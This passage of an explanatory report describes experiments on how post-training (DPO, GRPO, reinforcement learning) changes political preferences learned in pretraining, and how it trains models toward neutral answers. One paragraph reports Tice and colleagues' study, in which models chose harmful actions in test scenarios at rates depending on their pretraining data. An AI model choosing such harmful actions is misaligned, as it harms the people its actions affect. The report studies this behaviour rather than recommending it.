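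DPO preserved more of the earlier preference. A strongly Republican model stayed Republican after DPO on an even mixture, and needed a clear Democratic majority to become neutral. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models did not become neutral at any mixture. This sequence was the worst at removing the earlier preference, although it also amplified a new majority the least.

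A reversed preference may also be less stable. The researchers took some Llama models that had gone through three stages and trained them further towards the side they opposed. Models that had changed sides earlier switched back on 62% to 83% of the questions, while models that had kept the same preference throughout switched on 25% to 28%. The first training had evidently left traces that were not visible in the final answers.

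In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour chose the harmful action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterwards. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many descriptions of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so later training can suppress it more precisely. Post-training also reduced the ordinary model's harmful choices, to 34% when the prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Under the same prompt, the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose harmful actions only 9% of the time, so post-training did not eliminate the effect of the difference in pretraining.

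Developers can also train a model not to take sides. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) did this with only 300 examples in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their writers answered questions on disputed topics, such as whether to lower the American drinking age, and raters scored how fairly each answer presented the different views. After reinforcement learning on these examples, 99% of the model's answers counted as neutral. It did equally well on 30 topics that were not in the examples, so it had learned a general way of answering. Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure which side was more common in the pretraining text, but a model trained this way presents both sides regardless of which is more common.

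None of these experiments shows post-training reversing the majority political view a model learned from an ordinary pretraining corpus. OLMo 3 could not have shown this, because its post-training text leaned the same way as its pretraining text, only more strongly. The closest thing to an exception in Ceron and colleagues' results is Pythia, a base model that slightly favoured restrictions on migration although its training text leaned against them. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so this is weak evidence.
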